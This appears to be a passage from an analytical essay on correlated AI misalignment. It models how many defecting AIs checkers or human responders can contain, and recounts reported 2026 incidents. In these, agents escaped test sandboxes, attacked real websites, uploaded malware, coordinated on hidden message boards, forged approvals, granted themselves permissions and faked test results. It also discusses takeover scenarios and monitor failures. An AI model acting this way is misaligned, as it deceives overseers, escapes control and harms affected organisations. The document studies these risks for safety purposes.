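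The analysis concerns layers of protection on one AI, but it extends to many. If every developer depends on the same cheap techniques, a condition that makes them fail at one company could make them fail at all the others. The ten-model example involves this kind of shared flaw.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. Their summary table contradicts their text on whether deception and collusion are problems for iterated amplification, a technique in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs. But their main point about the three cheap techniques doesn't depend on that case.

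### One tester and four companies

In the summer of 2026, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during safety tests. Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July. The following week, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed that a model had attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Google was the last to disclose, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

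Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all used the same outside tester, an Israeli startup called Irregular. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup gave them access anyway. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company's spokesperson called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular later said the same of Google's. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* separates these cases from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test through an unknown software flaw.

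The four cases involved four AI developers, but all began with one vendor's fault, so they were not four independent losses of control. The fault only provided the opportunity, though. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told The Indian Express for *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* that the models then made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

Anthropic (2026) can be used to separate the two causes for Anthropic's own models. The four incidents it describes involved four Claude models in seven runs, each with a single agent that had no contact with other agents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that it was allowed to attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the session. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious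 software to a public code library, and 15 real systems installed that software.

Anthropic found two recurring flaws, a tendency to misread evidence in favour of finishing the task and a willingness to risk harm to finish it. It then rebuilt the situation as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models therefore responded quite differently to the same opportunity, though even the lower rate is too high.

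The developers' shared tester, Irregular, can't be the whole explanation, because similar behaviour appeared in AISI's exercise. When Järviniemi and colleagues simulated that incident with models from several developers, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on targets outside the exercise. Attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Claude Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Astra's rate is harder to interpret because it often recognised that it was in a simulation. Still, the pattern suggests that the way developers train capable agents is another shared cause.

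### What diversity buys and what it costs

Carlsmith sees differences between developers as a potential safeguard. If company A's model needs help from company B's to succeed, and company B trains its models in a notably different way, company B's model is more likely to stay on the human side. This is also a reason to use a monitor from a different developer. In the ten-model example, removing the shared flaw cuts the chance of six failures from 5% to 0.015%.

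Buying models from different companies may provide much less than that. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make similar mistakes even when different companies build them. People also most want to use the strongest models as monitors. Using different methods may be more useful. Anthropic found that monitors which read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing was real. The cyber misuse filters on another Anthropic model would have blocked the attack.

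Diversity can also mean accepting worse models. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right 98.4% of the time, but nobody could tell in advance which one to believe. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, the latest models were more accurate but also more alike, and firms that used them hired better applicants than firms that chose models at random. The tradeoff may differ for oversight, because a monitor that is slightly worse on average can still be valuable if it catches what the others miss.

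The downside of unrelated flaws is largest when a single AI can do the damage. Ten models with unrelated flaws are more likely to include at least one bad one than ten models that share the same flaws, and developers have to find and fix each flaw separately. The same trade-off applies to testers. If the four companies had hired four different firms, Irregular's mistake would have exposed only one of them. But four firms would also have had four chances to make a mistake, and a repair at one would not have helped the others.

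## How separate defections add up or cancel out

A shared flaw can make many AIs misaligned at once, but the total harm depends on how their acts combine. Sometimes the harm just adds up: if a thousand AI bookkeepers each hide one error, their employers have a thousand wrong entries, which they can probably tolerate, as shops tolerate shoplifting. Other acts do little harm until there are enough of them to cross a threshold.

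David Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled thresholds using agents that cannot see what the others are doing. Each agent *i* pushes some quantity by an amount $\alpha_i$, and the system breaks down if the total push exceeds *a*. The dangerous case is

$$\alpha_i < a \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i > a$$

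No agent can cause the breakdown alone, so someone who tests the agents one at a time will find nothing wrong. In Manheim's example of overfishing, each fleet sees only the fish in its own region, but if the total catch passes a certain level, the whole population collapses and recovers very slowly. He also mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

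The breakdown Manheim describes can happen without any misaligned agents, and all the agents may lose from it. If people also rely on misaligned AIs to police other AIs, each defection weakens that policing too.

### A hundred AIs

Suppose a society relies on 100 equally capable AIs that check one another, and that it takes three loyal AIs to contain one defector. The numbers are invented. With *d* defectors there are 100 − *d* loyal AIs left, so they can contain every defector only if

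$$100 - d \ge 3d, \quad \text{or} \quad d \le 25$$

Suppose there are 100 AIs and it takes three loyal ones to contain each defector. At 25 defections, all 75 loyal AIs are busy containing defectors. The 26th defection leaves 74 loyal AIs, which can contain 24 defectors, so two are at large. At 40 defections, 20 are at large. Past 25, each new defection adds about 1.3 on average to the number at large, because the AI that defects was also doing a third of the work of containing another.

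None of these AIs needs to know that any other has defected. But the calculation assumes that the defections overlap in time and that an AI can avoid containment only if there are too few checkers.

If it takes *r* loyal AIs to contain each defector, the limit is 100/(*r* + 1) defectors. The table compares this with a hundred dedicated checkers that never defect and watch a separate group of workers, for which the limit is 100/*r*.

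| Loyal AIs needed per defector | Limit if the AIs check each other | Limit with 100 checkers that never defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 33 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 33 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 |

Each defection also removes a checker, which matters most when containing a defector takes few loyal AIs. If it takes one, the loss of checkers halves the number of defectors that can be contained. If it takes nine, that number is low anyway, and losing the defectors' own help reduces it only slightly.

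Nobody knows the real ratio, and it must vary a lot with the task. A simple filter that blocks a known type of attack could hold back thousands of AIs, while one AI that has copied itself onto unknown computers could occupy many investigators. Checkers that cannot defect, such as human staff and conventional software, help only modestly at a ratio of three to one. Enough of them to do the work of 20 loyal AIs would raise the limit only from 25 to 30.

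A group of 100 unrelated AIs would be unlikely to reach the limit by chance. If each had an independent 10% chance of defecting, the chance of more than 25 defections would be about four in a million. As in the ten-model example, the argument therefore depends on a shared cause, though not on an alliance.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Christiano gave an early account of this loss of checkers in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that training could produce AIs that seek influence, because such AIs have a good reason to score well in training. He didn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals could lead an AI to seek influence, and far fewer match what its developers intend. But training changes successful systems gradually, so an AI might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to use good behaviour as a strategy.

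Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" uses the term "immune systems" for society's attempts to suppress influence-seeking. These attempts depend on the suppressor understanding something that the influence-seeker doesn't. Once AIs can outthink people, the immune systems have to be automated, and the training pressures that produce influence-seeking AIs can make the immune systems seek influence too.

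The hundred-AI calculation understates the problem, because a defector in Christiano's account can also compromise the immune system. Suppose each defector hides its tracks by corrupting records that one loyal AI depends on, which puts that AI out of action too. The condition becomes 100 − 2*d* ≥ 3*d*, and the limit falls from 25 to 20. Each defector acts only to protect itself, but it also makes defection easier for the others.

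Christiano expected influence-seeking AIs to start by being useful and looking harmless. Now and then one would fail badly. An automated company might disappear with the money, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down. He thought that if people were good at stopping small failures early, they might never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

Eventually, society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano thought such a failure would probably begin in a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail in response to the local shock, making it worse and pushing more systems into conditions unlike those they trained on, where they would start to fail too. Frightened people would then add failures of their own.

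In this account, some AIs break and others rebel. Failures could cascade through AIs in unfamiliar conditions even if every AI was trying to do its job. Christiano also expected influence-seeking AIs to stop behaving as intended because they had more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. He thought this would differ from an ordinary disaster mainly because these AIs would still be there afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. He also described a version without a visible catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order, find it has no effect, and then discover that their emergency response doesn't work either.

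One commenter on the post objected that the most influential AIs would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police each other. By analogy, the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but this is unlikely because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate. Another commenter replied that many Chinese commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without especially strong coordination, and that today's leaders refrain from coups because they have little to gain. AIs might have more to gain if they expected humans to take their influence back.

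The first commenter then suggested that the outcome depends on how powerful each AI is. A group of AIs that wants a catastrophe would struggle to coordinate against the others' opposition if each AI is about as powerful as a company today, but would find it fairly easy if each is about as powerful as a country. This is a serious objection to the part of Christiano's account that relies on incentives. It has less force against the cascade, because an AI that fails when its surroundings change isn't weighing what it has to lose. The warlords show that separate acts can bring down a central authority, but each of them already commanded an army, and few AIs would start from such a strong position.

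### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have already had a cascade among separate programs. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Andrei Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its account of events at length.

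At 2:32 p.m., when the market was already volatile, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of US shares. The company, which Mother Jones (2010) named as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

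High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to the passage quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). With few other buyers, they began rapidly trading contracts back and forth with each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program tracked volume, so this trading would have made it sell faster.

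By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange then automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. Many individual shares and funds kept falling because there were hardly any buyers for automatic sell orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, according to the official account that Kirilenko and colleagues quote. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

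The sale's share of the blame is disputed. The exchange's operator, CME, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and that market sentiment was clear before the sale began (response reproduced in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). Other researchers, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, found abnormal trading in the hours before the crash.

Economists have also become less inclined to blame the high-frequency traders. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made the fall worse. Their 2014 draft said the traders contributed to the crash by trading ahead of slower participants. The published version emphasises that they did not change how they traded when prices fell. It also reports that they and other short-term intermediaries together never held as many as 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of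 what the fund wanted to sell.

The crash therefore required nothing unusual from any program except one large, careless sale. The intermediaries normally absorbed other people's sales, as the loyal AIs absorb defections in the hundred-AI example, but once they reached their limit, they began to sell as well.

No program was resisting its owner, however, so the crash is evidence about cascades, not misalignment. It was also easy to stop because all E-mini trading ran through one exchange, which could pause it at once. US shares traded in many places and took longer to stabilize. A pause keeps programs from trading on the exchange, but it would do less against AIs that had already copied themselves elsewhere, and the harm would be harder to reverse.

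### When rivals obstruct each other

Misaligned AIs may want incompatible things, and they could then use up much of their effort working against each other. Manheim describes how this happens even among agents with compatible goals, when they bid for a fixed resource and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. If ten agents with equal bids all double them, each still gets a tenth of the resource but has less money left to make use of it.

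The hundred-AI example can include this kind of waste. Suppose that each additional defector distracts the others, reducing the effort needed to contain any one of them by 1% of the original three loyal AIs. With 25 defectors, containing each one would take about 2.3 loyal AIs, and the limit on how many defectors the loyal AIs could contain would rise from 25 to 32. If each additional defector saved 2%, there would be no limit, because the defectors would get in each other's way faster than the loyal AIs ran out. The limit disappears at about 1.4%. A small difference in how strongly the AIs obstruct each other could therefore determine whether rivalry only delays the failure or prevents it.

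The calculation probably overstates how much rivalry cancels out defections, because many defections are unrelated. Two AIs that each hide an error in a different company's accounts don't interfere with each other. AIs that compete for the same servers do, but they might damage the servers. And if one AI disables a monitor that was watching several AIs, its rivals are free of that monitor too. Rivals are good at stopping each other from gaining power, but much worse at undoing each other's damage to oversight. That damage matters because people can lose control through disruption alone.

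With a 2% saving, the calculation would count all 100 AIs as contained even if they all defected. Each would be fully occupied by its rivals, but people would have no loyal AI left.

### A balance that leaves people out

Some people think rivalry among AIs is a good reason not to worry much. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's 2021 report, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that a misaligned AI would appear in a world full of other advanced AIs, which would keep it in check. He thought society already works this way, with other countries holding back China, which he considered a very misaligned agent with an enormous population and army, and markets and laws holding back Amazon.

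He also thought it would be fairly easy to set one AI against another. American and Chinese military AIs, for instance, would have instructions to fight each other, and many narrower AIs would defend against hacking. He believed people would lose power only if the AIs failed in a very correlated way and collaborated from the beginning to deceive everyone. There would be many chances for one of them to expose the others.

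Carlsmith replied in comments on the review that AIs can hold each other in check without leaving people any power. In his example, several very powerful AIs each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched, so none can defeat the others, but people and their institutions can no longer compete with any of them. No single AI has taken over, but the AIs still steer the future towards maximising clicks.

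Carlsmith thought Aschenbrenner needed to show that people and the tools they can control would remain competitive in a world of rival AIs. People could do this by building aligned AIs as capable as the misaligned ones. They could also rely on other advantages, such as control over computing power or existing military strength, but Carlsmith expected these to help only temporarily, at best, if AIs kept improving. He doubted that setting one misaligned AI against another would be easy, since people would need to control the AI doing the fighting and would be tempted to give it more resources so that it won.

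Carlsmith also said that his argument needs many AIs to be misaligned but doesn't need them to collaborate. He thought widespread misalignment could easily happen if nobody has worked out how to align advanced AIs, and in that case he expected a lot of deception, though not according to a common plan. Aschenbrenner assumed that people would undo any bid for power short of a world takeover, but Carlsmith thought some smaller bids would go uncorrected and become part of the world's ongoing problems.

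Aschenbrenner's and Carlsmith's estimates were closer than the argument suggests. Aschenbrenner estimated that if misaligned AIs had already caused over a trillion dollars of damage, there was about a 20% chance that this would grow into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith's estimate was 40%. Carlsmith also took some comfort from the possibility that AIs would bargain with people and with each other rather than unite against humans.

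Carlsmith's reply seems logically right, and Aschenbrenner's examples don't answer it. People run the governments that restrain China and the courts that restrain Amazon, so humans hold power on every side of that balance. A balance among AIs would protect people only where some of the AIs still answered to them. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined such a case, in which AIs take over the United States and China but Japan's AIs and robot army stay under human control, leaving a patchwork of human and AI states. The commenter thought this less likely than either a full recovery or a nearly complete loss of control, because people with reasonably aligned AIs would use them to repair the damage, and people without them would lose what they had left.

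## How many incidents at once overwhelm human responders

The hundred-AI example is about how many defectors the loyal AIs can hold back at one moment. Human responders face a similar limit over time, because they have to investigate each incident, stop it and repair the damage, and the next one may begin before they finish. The response is saturated when incidents arrive faster than responders can handle them.

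### A queue with ten teams

Suppose ten teams respond to AI incidents, and each incident occupies one team for five days on average. Together the teams can finish two incidents a day. If incidents arrive independently and at random, and the teams take them in order, a standard queueing model (which also assumes that handling times vary a lot) gives the mean wait before a team starts work:

$$W=\frac{C}{N/S-\lambda}$$

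Here *N* is the number of teams, *S* the average number of days an incident takes, *λ* the number of incidents arriving per day, and *C* the chance that a new incident finds every team busy. *N*/*S* is the capacity, so the denominator is the teams' spare capacity.

| Incidents per day | Chance that every team is busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4% | under an hour |
| 1.6 | 41% | 1 day |
| 1.8 | 67% | 3.3 days |
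| 1.9 | 83% | 8.3 days |
| 1.98 | 96% | 48 days |
| over 2 | approaches 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 1.8 to 1.98 incidents a day adds only 10% to the work but makes the wait about fourteen times longer. The 48-day wait is a long-run average, though, and a queue that started empty would take years to get near it. A backlog also builds slowly under a slight overload. At 2.2 incidents a day, it would reach about 73 incidents after a year, a wait of just over a month, so responders would have time to notice and hire more staff. At four a day, they would have the same backlog in five weeks.

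The wait also depends on whether the teams share their work. If each of the ten teams belongs to a different company and handles only that company's incidents, the mean wait at 1.8 incidents a day rises from 3.3 days to 45, because one team can have a long queue while another has nothing to do. AI companies mostly investigate their own models, so their situation is closer to ten separate queues than to one shared queue.

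### Bursts and delays

A flaw that many AIs share could cause a burst of incidents, which the formula doesn't account for because it assumes that incidents arrive independently. If 40 extra incidents arrive in one day, teams that can handle two a day need about 200 days to catch up when the usual rate is 1.8 a day, but about 40 days when it is one a day. The number of simultaneous incidents that overwhelms responders therefore depends heavily on how busy they already were.

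Some incidents also get worse before responders reach them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable AI has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. After that, it may have spread to backup machines, and removing it takes much longer.

Suppose each day an incident waits adds a tenth of a day to the time needed to handle it. Once the wait reaches about 5.6 days, an incident takes about 5.6 days to handle, and ten teams can finish only 1.8 a day. If the wait grows any longer, the teams fall behind even at 1.8 arrivals a day, and each delay lengthens the next. Even without this effect, 22% of incidents would wait more than 5.6 days at that rate, so the teams would probably start falling behind before long.

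### Sorting the serious from the trivial

Responders can always take serious incidents first. If a tenth of all incidents are serious, a serious one waits about nine hours when 1.8 incidents arrive a day. At three a day, the backlog of minor incidents grows without limit, but a serious one still waits only about 14 hours. This is a good reason to doubt that trivial defections could paralyse the response to dangerous ones, but it depends on recognising the serious cases when they arrive.

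Small sorting errors can undo the advantage. Suppose monitors raise 100 alerts a day and only one is serious. A filter passes 95% of the serious alerts and 1% of the harmless ones to the teams, so one serious incident in twenty never reaches them. The teams receive 1.94 cases a day, about half of them false alarms. If a false alarm takes as long to investigate as a real incident, the mean wait is 15 days, and the teams cannot put real incidents first because they have to investigate a case to know whether it is real. If the filter passes 2% of the harmless alerts instead, the teams receive 2.93 cases a day and never catch up.

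OpenAI misjudged an alert before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised the alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. An internal team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier. More staff might not have helped, because responders saw the alert but misjudged it.

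A company can also misclassify an incident. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question to discuss in its research publications, according to a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It followed its security procedures for the Hugging Face attack, but not for an earlier episode in which its agents wrote messages to each other on a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers who uncovered the episode inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If they were right, OpenAI corrected the problem without telling the public, and other companies lost a chance to look for the same behaviour in their own agents.

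### The 2026 backlog

In September 2026, *Scoop* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills, 2026). The incidents included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitors. People familiar with the investigations expected the total to grow.

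The total is a poor measure of danger. It includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents caused no known harm in the real world. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a small rate of misbehaviour can produce a total this large. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test in which escaping was the only way to complete the task.

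Still, with a total this large, responders would depend heavily on sorting out which incidents need a full investigation. If there were 20,000 incidents, the ten teams in the example would need 27 years to investigate them all, and finishing within a year would take about 274 teams. If only 1% needed a full investigation, ten teams could finish in 100 days. OpenAI's own figures show how much the count depends on the definition. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the company told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state cited this in a lawsuit in November 2026, and no court had yet ruled on the case.

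OpenAI's search for past incidents is the best available evidence of how much work is involved. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company was going through about 50 petabytes of records, using roughly 7,000 advanced AI chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI systems picked out possible cases for human investigators to review. OpenAI had said the review would take months, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had gone more slowly than the company wanted.

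By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. Its update the day before had mentioned only dozens, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI also sends a notice when it cannot tell whether the information an agent reached was supposed to be public, so a notice doesn't always mean that an agent broke in. But each recipient still has to check its own systems, so one company's incident creates work for people elsewhere.

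### From June to September

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australian authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot.

The dates are clearer for another incident in June, when OpenAI's agents reached non-public historical data about bushfires on a New South Wales government website. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which draws on a report in the Guardian, says OpenAI discovered this about three months later, on 29 September, and told the state government after a 48-hour review.

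The queue model starts counting when responders learn of an incident, so it would have left out nearly all of this delay. A company's list of open cases can be short because it handles them quickly, or because most of its incidents are in records nobody has read. The delay may have done little harm in New South Wales, but an AI copying itself to other computers could have used those three months to spread.

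AI firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It also notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

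Governments may be less able to help than they were. Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026) reports that in January 2025 the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber threats. The administration also eliminated a third of the workforce at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects US infrastructure from attack, and proposed further cuts. If the ten teams in the example lost a third of their capacity, they could handle only about 1.3 incidents a day, and 1.8 a day would overwhelm them. The real effect is hard to estimate, since not everyone who left would have been responding to incidents.

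### Two backlogs in software security

Software security had backlogs like this before AI agents began breaking into systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds severity scores and other details to published software flaws in its National Vulnerability Database, which helps organisations decide which to fix first. In early 2024, NIST sharply reduced this work and a backlog built up. By March 2025, NIST said it was again processing flaws at about its old rate, but the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen by 32% in 2024.

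AI has made the same problem worse for curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of the security reports the project had received that year were AI-generated junk. Only about one report in twenty described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to a few hours each. In January 2026, the project announced that it would stop paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities, to remove an incentive for sending bad reports.

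No AI defected in either case. People sent curl the reports, usually hoping for a reward, and none of them needed to want the team to fail. The curl case is the closer parallel to uncoordinated resistance, because separate people acting for private gain used up the time of a small team that many others relied on. It also shows that responders who can't work any faster can reduce the number of incoming reports, as curl could by withdrawing its offer of a reward. It may be much harder to reduce the number of incidents that misaligned AIs cause.

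### Exercises and plans

RAND, a US research organisation, ran an exercise called *Robot Insurgency* four times to test how officials might respond to a larger incident. Participants played the US president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they put a high priority on finding out quickly who was responsible.

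Many participants in the exercise thought that existing capabilities would be insufficient, and that if a rogue AI was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so widely. These are opinions about an invented scenario. But identifying the attacker would probably be a bigger problem in uncoordinated resistance than in the exercise. Investigators who traced one attack to one AI would learn little about who was behind the others, and might waste time looking for a common plan that did not exist.

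Researchers began proposing response plans in 2025. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended a shared definition of these incidents, better coordination between companies and governments, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. Coordination could let teams share work, as in the ten-team example. Mandatory reporting would lengthen the queue at first without adding incidents, because responders would learn of ones that companies now keep to themselves.

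Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts events into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control, according to how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. It also recommends limiting what AIs can access and are permitted to do, which should prevent some incidents. A weakness of grading each event separately is that a thousand simultaneous deviations could each count as minor but together occupy every responder.

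Gruetzemacher's plan depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. For accidents, such as a cascade among AIs, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that act fast and are easy to reset, like the pause that stopped the fall in E-mini prices in 2010. For an AI that is working against people, he recommends increasingly severe steps, from isolating one system to shutting down networks, and keeping each one in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

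Uncoordinated resistance falls between his categories because each AI opposes people deliberately, but the AIs share no strategy. A circuit breaker could stop many of them at once, but they would still be misaligned when it reset. Keeping each AI restricted until people had verified that it was safe would be more reliable, but each incident would occupy teams for much longer.

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before neutralising the threat puts people back where they started. In the queue model, if a tenth of the incidents that teams thought they had resolved come back, 1.8 new incidents a day become 2.0 to handle, which is the ten teams' full capacity.

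### Can AIs staff the response?

OpenAI says it is investing significantly more in the ability to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and it already uses AI for much of this work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model reached the live internet during training in September, the company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke in.

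The September alarm is better evidence than the replay, in which OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. Fifteen minutes is a large improvement on the three months it took to find the New South Wales incident, but both results measure how quickly the company noticed a problem, not how quickly it could repair one.

AI can speed up the response only until the remaining human work becomes the limit. Suppose one of the five days spent on each incident requires a person, perhaps to decide whether to shut a system down or to deal with the organisation that was harmed. Even if AIs did the other four days' work instantly, the ten teams could handle at most ten incidents a day. That is five times as many as before and would often be enough, but a burst of incidents could still exceed it.

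AI responders can also fail for the same reason as the systems they investigate. If one of ten AI teams defects, capacity falls to 1.8 incidents a day, so a manageable rate becomes unsustainable, and the defection is itself another incident. Even a responder that doesn't want to help the AI it is investigating could make the same mistake. Using AIs from a different developer would reduce this risk, though probably by less than it seems, because capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

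### Can one recall stop them all?

A recall is the most powerful response to the overload in the queue model, because it removes a cause of incidents instead of handling them one at a time. Suppose 2.5 incidents arrive each day and 80% come from one flawed model. Withdrawing that model cuts arrivals to 0.5 a day, and ten teams that were falling behind could then clear a backlog of 100 in about 67 days. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model involved, according to Quartz (2026). In September, it paused training of its most capable models.

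A recall prevents new incidents more easily than it repairs old ones. After OpenAI withdrew the model, it was still searching its records and had to notify the organisations its agents had affected. A recall also does not reach copies outside the developer's servers, including any whose weights the developer has published. If models from several developers share a flaw, each developer has a reason to wait until somebody proves that its own model is affected.

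Someone also has to order the recall. Marcus (2026) complained in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that the US government had ordered no product recall by 26 September. Marcus is a persistent critic of the AI industry, and a government could reasonably have hesitated because most of the incidents had caused no known harm. Still, the lack of a recall suggests that mostly minor incidents may not lead to one even when they keep investigators fully occupied.

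Recalling AI systems does more harm as people come to depend on them. OpenAI could restrict an experimental model without disrupting many people's lives. Withdrawing AIs that run warehouses, hospitals and power grids would be a disaster, and if the responders used the same model, they would lose it too. At the extreme, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, which would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. He therefore recommends preparing backup supplies and power, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect people to survive it.

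## How many minor defections wear down control

The queue model includes only defections that somebody notices and thinks worth investigating. Many are too small for that, such as an agent skipping a tedious check or recording that a test passed without running it. Erosion is the gradual weakening of human control by such acts, none of which provokes a response by itself. Peasants who deliberately work slowly weaken a landlord's control in a similar way.

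### What small acts damage

Chin and colleagues describe control as depending on a loop in which people sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Logs and evaluations help people sense, skill helps them decide, and safeguards such as permissions and approval rules let them intervene. A minor defection that weakens any of these, such as disabling a log, may do no direct harm but makes later defections easier.

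AI agents have already tampered with all of these except human skill. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected cases that users had posted on X. In one, Claude wrote itself a message approving a website's deployment, deployed the site, and then told the user that they had approved it. A Gemini agent edited a file to give itself permission to change a code repository that it was only supposed to read. Another coding agent made up data to make it look as if it had repaired a faulty dashboard, "so you'd stop being angry". A fake approval corrupts a log, invented results corrupt a test, and a changed permission disables a safeguard. The evidence is mostly screenshots, which can mislead, and these three acts did little harm beyond the projects involved.

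Human skill can decline even if no AI defects. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors started using AI to spot growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so something else may explain the fall. If people who review AI work lose skill in the same way, a reliable AI could erode their skill more than an unreliable one, because they would have fewer reasons to look closely.

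### The stock of unrepaired damage

Let $D_t$ be the number of unrepaired defections in month *t*. Then

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + Nrm - R_t$$

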